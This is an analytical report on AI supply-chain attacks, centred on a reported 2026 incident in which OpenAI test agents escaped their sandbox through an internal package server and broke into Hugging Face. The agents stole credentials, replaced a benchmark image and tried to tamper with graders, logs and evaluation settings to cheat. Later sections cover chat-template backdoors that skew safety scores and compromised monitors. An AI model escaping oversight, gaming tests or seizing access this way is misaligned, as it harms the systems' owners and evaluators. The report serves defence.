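In the 2026 campaigns, attackers uploaded harmful files and waited for people to choose them. Someone who breaks into a hub, or into the server that supplies a company's machines with software, could instead change files that people already trust. The most serious known case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing, and some of the weak points had been visible for years.

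### Leaked tokens, the conversion service and Spaces

An access token lets a program act for a Hugging Face user without a password, and programmers sometimes leave tokens in code they publish. In late 2023 the security company Lasso Security searched Hugging Face and GitHub and found 1,681 tokens that still worked. They gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google, and 655 of the tokens allowed changes as well as reading. A thief with a token that allowed changes to a well-known model could have replaced the model under its real name.

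In February 2024 HiddenLayer reported that Hugging Face's service for converting pickle files to safetensors had the weakness that Trail of Bits had found in the conversion script a year earlier. HiddenLayer demonstrated the weakness but did not report an attack. It warned that an attacker could steal the token of the service's account and use it to propose changes to any public repository. Maintainers were used to genuine requests from that account, so a false one would have looked routine. But they ignored most of the genuine requests, which would have limited the damage.

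On 31 May 2024 Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to Spaces, its service for hosting small applications. Application owners can store secrets there, such as passwords and tokens for other services, and the company suspected that the intruder had read some of them. It cancelled tokens it found among those secrets and advised users to replace others, but did not say how many people were affected.

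### How AI agents broke into Hugging Face

The July break-in began with an OpenAI test of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it never meant to release. OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests how well AI agents find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Of the tasks the agents discussed with each other, 93% were among these 198.

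OpenAI had not given the agents direct internet access, but they gained it by exploiting previously unknown flaws in an internal server that supplied software packages. They then guessed that Hugging Face might hold material from the benchmark.

On 9 July the agents took over a machine that a customer of the cloud company Modal was using to run code, and made it their base. The two main timelines differ on when the agents first ran a command with full administrator rights there. Hugging Face's timeline gives 04:01 UTC, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, while OpenAI's report gives 11:34. The companies worked partly from different logs, which may explain the gap.

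The next day, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset on the site, confirmed that they gave write access, and shared them with other agents. Leaked tokens were still a practical problem more than two years after Lasso's search.

On 11 July an agent uploaded a malicious dataset. Three minutes later, the Hugging Face service that shows the first rows of datasets opened the file and returned some of the service's own settings, including credentials. That afternoon the agents exploited a second weakness, which let a dataset run commands on the service's machines. Hugging Face had already removed dataset loading scripts from its library, but the service's own loader still acted on settings that a dataset's author supplied.

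The agents ran code on 41 of the service's machines. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one machine to administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of servers managed together). They collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, source code, internal network and messaging system, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

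#### Scale and detection

Hugging Face's timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Most of them fell on a single day, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face's animated replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, shows the peak on 11 July, the day the agents got in.

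The number of actions is a better measure of the agents' persistence than of the damage. Hugging Face sorted the actions into about 6,280 clusters of related steps. Many of the actions took place on the outside machine and never touched the company's systems.

The losses of customer data were much smaller. In a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the company reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related benchmark. The only customer records they read were technical data about dataset searches. According to OpenAI's report, an agent downloaded one private 731 MB CyberGym file on 12 July.

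Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Its staff then tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own servers, which also kept the credentials in the logs inside the company.

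On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible, and it asked as a customer whether its data were affected. Three days later it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its response. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

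### What the finding of no tampering can establish

An attacker with this much access might have altered models that millions of people download. In its first disclosure, on 16 July, Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces. It also said it had checked its container images (ready-made software environments) and published packages and found them clean.

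The finding about images and packages is the stronger of the two because a company can check whether a package has been changed. It can rebuild the package from trusted source code and compare the result with the published file, or compare the published file's hash with one recorded before the break-in. Hugging Face does not explain in the disclosure which check it used.

Hugging Face reported only that it had found no sign of changes to models or datasets. It could hardly have inspected the weights of millions of models, and a small malicious change to weights is hard to recognise anyway. It probably relied on its logs and on each repository's Git history, which would show a commit if an agent had altered a model in the usual way.

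That commit might look legitimate if the agent had used a stolen token, because it would appear under the token owner's name. The agents held at least 14 such tokens. Hugging Face advised users to review recent activity and replace their tokens, which is good advice because the owner is most likely to notice a change they did not make. An intruder with administrator access might also be able to change stored files without creating a commit. The altered file would no longer match its recorded fingerprint, unless the intruder changed the fingerprint too.

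While stopping the attack, Hugging Face staff recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside machine and matched them with records from the site. The agents had encrypted many of their commands, and Hugging Face could read most but not all of these. OpenAI later examined the same events using its own records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Its report does not describe any altered public model either. An extensive change to the site's models would probably have appeared in at least one company's records, although a small one could have been missing from both.

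The agents' motives are less reassuring, because the agents altered files when it helped them. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That fits agents trying to do well on a benchmark, and nothing suggests that they had a reason to put a backdoor in a popular model. But on 13 July they changed one of Hugging Face's private source code repositories, opened a draft pull request and got the repository's automated testing system to run their code. The change never reached a release, but it shows why Hugging Face needed to check its published packages and could not assume that agents looking for test answers would leave them alone.

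OpenAI's report also says that one group of agents reused a public dataset repository to store private data they had taken. It does not say who owned the repository. If the agents had created it, their use of it would be consistent with Hugging Face's finding about users' content.

Developers who downloaded a model before 9 July can compare its fingerprint with that of the current version. If the two match, nobody has changed the file in between. Developers who first downloaded the model after the break-in can check it only if the publisher has released a signature or a fingerprint somewhere else.

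### How the account changed

Hugging Face published its first disclosure three days after cutting off the agents, before it knew whose they were. Later disclosures added facts and corrected some early descriptions.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An AI agent entered through a malicious dataset and reached internal datasets and credentials. The company did not know which model was involved or whether customer data were affected. |
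| 21 July | OpenAI | The agents were its own, and wanted the benchmark's solutions. They had left the test environment through a flaw in the package server. |
| 27 July | Hugging Face | The agents accessed five customer datasets. |
| 28 July | OpenAI | The package server was a product called Artifactory. The agents had also used four accounts on other services. |
| 26 August | OpenAI | The agents had reached 41 machines and changed a private source code repository. |

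In July, Hugging Face suggested that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model, but neither guess was right. The company also first described both weaknesses in its dataset service as ways to run code. Its later timeline shows that one of them only exposed files. Such corrections are normal for a disclosure written within days, and neither affects the finding about public models.

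The explanation of the motive changed more. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution for ExploitGym and had taken test solutions from Hugging Face. In its timeline, Hugging Face also treats the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions.

Outside researchers later found that this explanation was incomplete. Two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Redwood Research (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and about 700 attacked Hugging Face. According to its shorter summary, the agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or credentials. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly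 5% of the activity, and the internal research model for most of the rest.

iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* presents this as a new story in which the agents wanted to hide cheating from a check that would never have taken place. "New" is a little strong, since some agents did look for solutions and the five datasets seem to have contained them. With hundreds of agents there was probably never a single motive. The evidence comes from the reasoning that the agents wrote while working, which is more direct than anything Hugging Face could see in July but may not be a complete record of why they acted.

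### The package server inside OpenAI

OpenAI's test machines got their software from an internal copy of Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog, which also scans models for malware. This let agents install packages without contacting the internet directly. Companies keep internal copies of models for similar reasons. But a server that every test machine can reach also connects those machines to each other and, if it fetches new packages itself, to the internet. Dubach describes the server as an allowed dependency that became a path to the internet.

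Agents began using the server as a meeting place by accident. In May an agent in a training run needed a file it could not get, and left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own. By 26 June, agents had given themselves administrator rights on the server.

A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents that were using the server as a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' heavy use made the server unavailable. Staff found an unauthorised account, rebuilt the server and blocked the flaw they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July. One day later the agents had a new message board and access to the internet. OpenAI says the people in charge of incident response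 had not understood how important the message board was.

#### A replaced benchmark image

Beginning on 9 July, agents used the server to attack OpenAI's own tests. They got it to store their own container image under the name of a trusted CyberGym image. Any test machine that later requested the CyberGym image could have received and run the agents' version. The agents wanted this to happen on the machine they were supposed to break into, so that they could complete their task.

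OpenAI confirmed that the agents had replaced the image in the server's store, but found no evidence that any machine had fetched or run the replacement. The agents had not changed the original image at its source, so a researcher who inspected it there would have found nothing wrong. As with a reused name on Hugging Face, a machine that requested the image by its correct name could have received the replacement. Requesting the image by its fingerprint instead should expose the substitution, if the machine checks the fingerprint itself.

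#### Grading code and evaluation settings

OpenAI treats the events of 19 July as separate from the break-in at Hugging Face. That day, agents based on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left on the package server. They used these keys to regain administrator access, and agents then reached other parts of OpenAI's research systems. They read 956 stored secrets and took control of connections inside a live evaluation. One agent solved its assigned challenge in the intended way, three minutes before staff began shutting down the tests.

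Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, quotes an account from OpenAI that is fuller than its August report, which does not mention grading code. In this account, five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. This goes further than reading answers from a stolen dataset, because someone who can change how a test runs and knows how it assigns marks may be able to produce a false result that looks genuine.

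The public account of 19 July depends almost entirely on OpenAI, because METR's investigation with Redwood Research focused mostly on 7 to 13 July and did not cover the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems (METR, 2026). OpenAI has little reason to exaggerate an embarrassing failure, but it could have missed something, and the grading code became known months after the first disclosure.

OpenAI stopped using Artifactory in this research environment. JFrog fixed the flaws, and Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, counted eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI in JFrog's release notes. Other companies that run Artifactory also needed the update, even if they had never tested a model on ExploitGym.

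### Attacks through public package registries

AI developers also depend on public package registries, where programmers share code libraries. Developers expect to run the code in a package, so an attacker there does not need to hide code in a weight file.

In December 2022 an attacker targeted people who installed PyTorch's nightly build, a test version that its developers update every day. The build needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own server. The attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages, and the standard installer installed that version instead. On Linux machines, the malicious package collected system details, SSH keys (which programmers use to log in to other computers) and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, and sent them to the attacker.

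PyTorch warned anyone who had installed the nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December to remove it. The stable version was unaffected. The developers then renamed the package and reserved the old name on PyPI. Victims had followed PyTorch's official instructions, so choosing a publisher more carefully would not have helped them.

In March 2026, attackers uploaded to PyPI two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that lets a program use many companies' models through one interface. They had obtained the project's publishing credentials through an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner the project used. The malicious versions searched for cloud keys, SSH keys and other credentials. PyPI blocked them within hours, but Mercor, which supplies training data to AI labs, later said it was among those affected.

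The LiteLLM attackers used the project's real name and account, as someone with a stolen Hugging Face token could do with a model. Developers who had pinned their systems to an earlier version of the library were safe, while those whose systems automatically installed the newest version were exposed. Loading only safetensors files would have made no difference, because the harmful code was in the software around the model.

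## How much these compromises threaten labs and safety research

The criminals behind most of these attacks wanted passwords and cryptocurrency. An AI lab has more to lose, including the weights of unreleased models and the tests it relies on to judge whether a model is safe. An attacker could do that kind of harm in four ways, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Route | Grade | Missing from the known cases |
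|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials lead to theft of secrets or weights | Observed for credentials, only argued for weights | A lab's weights stolen this way |
| A tampered model gives false safety results | Shown in a laboratory | A wrong conclusion about a model's safety |
| Somebody leaks or alters a benchmark or its grader | Observed | A false published result |
| A compromised model or tool filters data or monitors other systems | Only argued | Any failure of an AI filter or monitor caused this way |

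### From stolen credentials to stolen weights

In May 2026 a self-spreading attack on TanStack, a collection of free code for building user interfaces, reached two AI labs. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that malware on two employees' devices got into some of the internal code repositories those employees could open and stole a small number of credentials. The repositories held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company replaced the certificates and told Mac users to update their apps. It found no sign that anyone had used the stolen credentials or taken its intellectual property.

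At the French lab Mistral, the attack affected one developer's device and then spread to Mistral's own packages, which customers use to connect to its models. Malicious versions appeared on npm and PyPI. Mistral (2026) says the PyPI version collected credentials from Linux machines that imported it, while the npm versions did not work. Each was online for less than four hours, and Mistral reports no effect on its infrastructure. However, the hackers offered what they said were 450 Mistral code repositories to the highest bidder, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. That number comes from the hackers, who were trying to sell the data, and Mistral had not confirmed which data they held.

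Attackers compromised both labs through software packages, not model files. A malicious model could start the same attack chain, because its code would run with the same privileges as a package's. But an attacker who wants the weights has to complete every step in this table.

| What the attacker needs | Controls that can stop it |
|---|---|
| Somebody at the lab runs the attacker's code | Safe formats, restricted loaders, reviewed internal copies |
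| The machine holds useful credentials | An isolated machine with no access to production systems |
| The credentials leave the machine | No outgoing network access |
| They still work when the attacker tries them | Short-lived credentials, a second login factor |
| They open the place where the lab keeps its weights | Separate storage, few authorised people |
| The weights leave the lab without anyone stopping the transfer | Limits on outgoing data, monitoring |

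At OpenAI the malware ran, found credentials and sent some of them out. There is no sign that it got further.

A chain this long helps the defender. If an attacker had a 50% chance at each of the six steps, and the steps were independent, the whole attack would succeed about 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶). But over 50 separate attempts, the chance of at least one success would rise to about 54%. In practice, the steps aren't independent, because a lab that lets researchers load untested models on their everyday laptops has probably weakened several of these controls at once.

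#### Where the controls fall short

A short-lived credential might expire an hour after it is stolen, so it would be useless to anyone who bought it a week later. It gives less protection while the malware is still running, because the malware may be able to request a new one. It also fails if the attacker steals the key that issues credentials, which is how agents regained control of the package server at OpenAI in July.

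Blocking outgoing traffic works only if the block has no exceptions that attackers can use. Many labs will want to allow Hugging Face, but in July the agents used a public dataset on that site to send commands to the machines they had taken over and to receive the results. A machine that loads unfamiliar models should therefore have no internet connection of its own and get its files from another machine.

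Delaying new packages is an easier measure. OpenAI had begun to introduce a setting that delays the installation of newly published versions, but the two affected devices did not have it yet. A one-day delay would have kept out the malicious versions of Mistral's packages, which were gone by then.

Weights are harder to steal than passwords because of their size. Copying out a two-terabyte model would take 2.3 days at 10 megabytes a second and about 231 days at 100 kilobytes a second. An attacker who compressed the file to a tenth of its size would still need more than three weeks at the lower speed. Limiting transfer speed would not protect passwords, which fit in a few kilobytes.

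### RAND's security levels

How much protection a lab needs depends on who is attacking it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed more than 30 experts and defined five security levels for protecting model weights. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of its requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Check a program's reputation before using it |
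| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Keep weights on servers only, review suppliers' security |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Use dedicated devices for weights, and as little outside code as possible in programs that read them |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Isolate weight storage, limit outgoing data in hardware, run only approved programs |
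| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Keep stored weights on a disconnected network, use software only from in-house developers or extremely reliable suppliers |

The hub campaigns of 2026 mostly look like attacks that SL2 should stop, since they targeted anyone who downloaded the files. A lab at SL2 could still lose an employee's passwords, but those passwords should not be enough to copy the weights. An attacker who built a malicious model for a specific lab would belong higher on the scale.

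RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including compromising the machine-learning supply chain (hardware, software and models). The experts it consulted largely agreed that nobody knows how feasible the AI-specific methods are. RAND considers this uncertainty a reason for concern and warns that even core machine-learning tools from trusted organisations may be insecure. The experts broadly agreed on what a lab should do for security levels 1 and 2 (SL1 and SL2), but disagreed sharply about defending against the most capable attackers. Some thought SL3 would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. In 2024, RAND believed that SL5, its highest level, was not yet possible.

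Some labs may not meet even the lower security levels. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, said that some lab researchers still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expected this to become rarer. SL2 already prohibits it. A single malicious file on such a laptop could give an attacker direct access to the weights, bypassing half the steps in the attack chain.

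Later work has extended the levels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* turns the top level into a standard for AI data centres. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal research know-how, which is spread across code, documents and conversations and can leak through a glimpse of somebody's screen. Because code contains some of this know-how, a stolen code repository can be a serious loss even if the weights are safe.

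OpenAI is rebuilding its research systems after the July break-in. High-risk model code must run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network isolation, and it can send traffic only to approved destinations. These changes are sensible, but the old system was also supposed to be isolated, and the agents got out through a service it allowed them to use.

RAND's security levels address theft, and RAND explicitly excludes model integrity, meaning whether someone has altered the model. This matters for safety research because a lab could meet SL4 and still publish a wrong result about a model that someone had tampered with.

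### A tampered model under study

For a tampered model to produce a false safety result, the following all have to happen:

1. A researcher loads the tampered copy. Downloading from the original publisher prevents this, unless the attacker controls the publisher's account or the hub.
2. The researcher's checks miss the change. Comparing every file with the original, and not just the weights, should expose it.
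3. The change affects the prompts in the study. A backdoor that reacts to a phrase nobody tests has no effect on the result.
4. The result looks plausible. Researchers are more likely to investigate a bizarre score than a slightly disappointing one.
5. Nobody repeats the study with an independent copy before other people rely on it.

Experiments have shown that altered templates and tokenizers can change the output a model appears to give, and attackers have put altered templates on Hugging Face. The claim that a changed answer could lead to a wrong conclusion about safety still rests on argument, but the argument is fairly short, as an example shows.

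#### Two evaluators, one set of weights

Suppose Ana and Ben each test how truthful the same open model is. Ana downloads it from the developer's repository. Ben downloads a repackaged copy from another account, whose owner changed only the chat template. When a prompt contains the phrase "please answer precisely", Ben's template adds a hidden instruction to give wrong answers that sound right.

They use the same 500 questions, 100 of which contain the trigger phrase. The accuracy figures below are rounded averages from Fogel and colleagues' experiment, which used the same trigger.

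| | Ana, original copy | Ben, repackaged copy |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the weight file | Same | Same |
| 400 questions without the phrase | 360 correct (90%) | 360 correct (90%) |
| 100 questions with the phrase | 90 correct (90%) | 15 correct (15%) |
| All 500 | 450 correct (90%) | 375 correct (75%) |

Ben reports that the model is noticeably less truthful. If both copies had a true accuracy of 90%, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points on 500 questions, so a 15-point gap needs an explanation. Ben may look for it in the wrong place, though, because the matching fingerprints seem to prove that the two models are identical, when they prove only that the weights are identical.

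If Ben ran the test again on the same copy, he would get about 75% each time, because repetition reduces only random error and this error isn't random. He needs to repeat the test with Ana's copy or compare the two templates. Comparing their output for one ordinary question could miss the problem, because the two texts are identical when the question doesn't contain the phrase. If Ben puts all 500 questions through both templates, which doesn't require running the model, exactly 100 pairs of texts will differ, and he will be able to read the hidden instruction. He can confirm the cause by loading the repackaged copy with Ana's template, which will return the score to 90%.

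In this example the template is a separate file. A GGUF model stores the template in the same file as the weights, so even a harmless change to the template changes the fingerprint of the whole file. Ben would then have to compare the tensors and the template separately.

The gap between Ana's and Ben's scores also depends on how often the trigger phrase appears. If it appears in a share *p* of the questions, Ben's score is 90 − 75*p*. With five such questions out of 500, his score would be about 89%, and nobody would notice the difference from Ana's 90%. The model would still give wrong answers to most people who used the phrase.

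#### A model that looks too safe

Ben's false result makes the model look worse than it is. A template could also make a dangerous model look safe, by adding an instruction to refuse any prompt that resembles a well-known safety test. Fogel and colleagues point out that a template can enforce safety rules that are harder to get around than those in an ordinary system prompt. An attacker could use the same ability to mislead an evaluator, who might have little reason to question a reassuring score.

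Small changes to a model's prompt can shift its safety scores. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of whether models refuse unsafe requests, tested five models under different settings. Adding a system prompt lowered the rate at which they complied by 2 to 16%, even when the prompt asked only for helpfulness. Using the wrong prompt template also changed the scores noticeably. The models are old now, but the results suggest that a hidden instruction could shift a safety score, and that two honest evaluators could disagree because one of them set up the model badly. Evaluators who get different results should suspect a mistake before they suspect an attacker.

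It isn't clear who would want to falsify a safety result this way. Thieves have no use for a false result, and a developer who wants their own model to pass has easier ways to influence the test. The likeliest attacker may be someone who wants a modified model to be accepted, or a state that wants a rival to misjudge the model, but no known case supports either guess.

### Leaked and altered tests

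Most of the evidence about the threat to tests comes from the July break-in, which began with agents escaping from an evaluation rather than with a harmful download. For a leak to distort a result, somebody has to obtain the private material, the tested model has to benefit from it, and the evaluators have to accept the score. The agents met the first condition by copying private benchmark files. One agent also read ten protected rows of an evaluation dataset on Hugging Face, according to OpenAI.

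An agent that obtained leaked, working answers to all the ExploitGym tasks that no model had solved could have raised its score by up to 22 percentage points. Those tasks may also be useful as a warning. If a model suddenly solves a task that seems impossible, evaluators have a strong reason to check how it did so. Every benchmark could include a few such tasks.

Once private test questions have leaked, developers of later models may unknowingly train on them. Evaluators then need new questions, because rerunning the test or using a clean copy of it cannot fix the problem.

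Altering a test or its grader takes more access than copying it. The attacker has to change the version that will run, keep its output looking normal, and hope that nobody runs a clean copy. As far as OpenAI could tell, the benchmark image that the agents replaced never ran. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to get the grader to accept it from the outside, partly by tampering with logs. OpenAI says it observed attempts to falsify records of the agents' tool use, but none changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately received.

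That protection came from keeping the records where the agents could not edit them. In an earlier training task, a similar separation failed. An agent had to rebuild a software library that it could test but not read. It found a way into the environment where the original was stored, copied the answer and received full credit. Training on the false score rewarded the cheating and made more of it likely. OpenAI found that cheating of this general kind had increased over the training runs behind the July incident.

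Evaluators can therefore run the grader on a separate machine that the model cannot reach, keep the logs there, and load test images by fingerprint. For an important result, a second team should run the test from its own copy.

### Compromised filters and monitors

Developers use models to filter harmful text out of training data and to monitor other models for misbehaviour. If an attacker had tampered with one of these models, everything it approved would be suspect. For example, a research group might use a downloaded open model to remove instructions for making weapons from its training data, without knowing that the model's chat template includes an instruction to approve any document containing a certain phrase. For this to do harm, the attacker would also have to get documents with that phrase into the data, the group would have to rely on this filter alone, and the documents that got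 through would have to change the trained model enough to matter.

There is no known case of this, and no experiment described here tested the whole chain. The grade is low for that reason, but the idea is plausible. The template experiments show that a trigger can override a model's normal task, and a filter is a model with a narrow task, so a trigger might override it too. Attackers have already used a compromised security tool to reach other software, starting with the scanner Trivy and going on to steal LiteLLM's publishing credentials. RAND mentions a related possibility, in which one step towards stealing weights is to manipulate a model that detects malicious network traffic.

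Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July attack logs, which shows how a defender can come to depend on an open-weight model. A tampered model could have skipped certain log entries and caused staff to overlook part of the break-in, though there is no reason to think that anything was wrong with the copy they used. Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model "vetted and ready before an incident", which is much easier than checking one during an attack.

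The best protection is a second filter based on a different model from a different source, because the attacker would have to compromise both. People can also read a random sample of the documents the filter approved. If 2% of the approved documents are harmful, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% are harmful, the chance falls to 14%, so sampling is a poor defence against an attacker who needs only a few documents to get through.

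Large labs probably face less danger from this route, since they can build filters and monitors from their own models. OpenAI plans to have such monitors alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. Groups without a strong model of their own are more likely to download one.

### How worried to be

One argument that the danger is serious is that a safety team comparing open models may load dozens of unfamiliar ones, including models that strangers have modified to remove their safety training. Even a popular model may reach the team as a version quantized by a stranger.

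Academics and small safety groups often cannot afford security staff or a separate network for testing. A student may load a suspicious model on the same laptop that holds a token for the university's computing cluster. If the group also works with a large lab, an attacker may value its accounts more than its research.

Dependence on a few hubs makes tampering harder to detect. Ana and Ben discovered their problem because they had different copies. If an attacker had changed the developer's repository, both would have downloaded the same altered template and reported the same wrong score, and other researchers would have treated the agreement as confirmation. Two downloads from one hub are independent copies only if one was made before the change. Hugging Face found no sign of altered public models in July, but the agents' level of access shows that a compromise of the whole hub is realistic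 enough to plan for.

One reason for less concern is that the people who put malware on Hugging Face mostly showed little interest in AI research. The most valuable closed weights are also not on public hubs, so a hub account alone gives no access to them, and a lab that tests its own closed model doesn't download it from someone else. Large labs can afford isolated machines, and the damage at OpenAI in May was limited.

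This case is strong when applied to the theft of weights by ordinary criminals. But the argument from motive is weaker than it looks, because thieves can sell what they don't want themselves. The group that offered Mistral's code to the highest bidder didn't need to be interested in language models, as long as a buyer was. The argument from isolation holds only where a lab has finished isolating its systems, and OpenAI had not finished doing so on the two devices hit in May.

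Neither point about large labs helps a small safety group much. It has no closed weights to lose, but its results can still be wrong, and its credentials can still give an attacker access to other systems. The most useful precautions take few resources. The group can load unfamiliar models on a spare machine that holds no passwords and is disconnected from the network once the files are on it. It can record a hash of every file, including the template and tokenizer, and ask a colleague to repeat any surprising result using a separately obtained copy. That check is also worth doing for a reassuring result that many people will rely on.

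### The lack of public cases

None of the incidents described here led to a confirmed theft of a lab's weights through a model file or software package, or to a false safety result later traced to tampering. RAND counts one leak of a leading model, and arguably a second, involving models from Meta and Mistral, but attributes neither to this route.

The lack of known cases of weight theft is modest evidence that such theft is rare, and it is stronger evidence about criminals than about states. A criminal who stole a famous model would probably try to sell or publish it, and the news would spread, whereas a state would keep the theft quiet. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and many such intruders stay hidden for years.

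The lack of reported incidents is much weaker evidence against false safety results than against theft. A theft can leave an odd login or a large transfer in the logs, but a false result looks like any other number in a paper. To discover it, someone would have to repeat the work with a clean copy of the model, notice the difference and then examine the files. Researchers who attribute the difference to other settings may never examine them.
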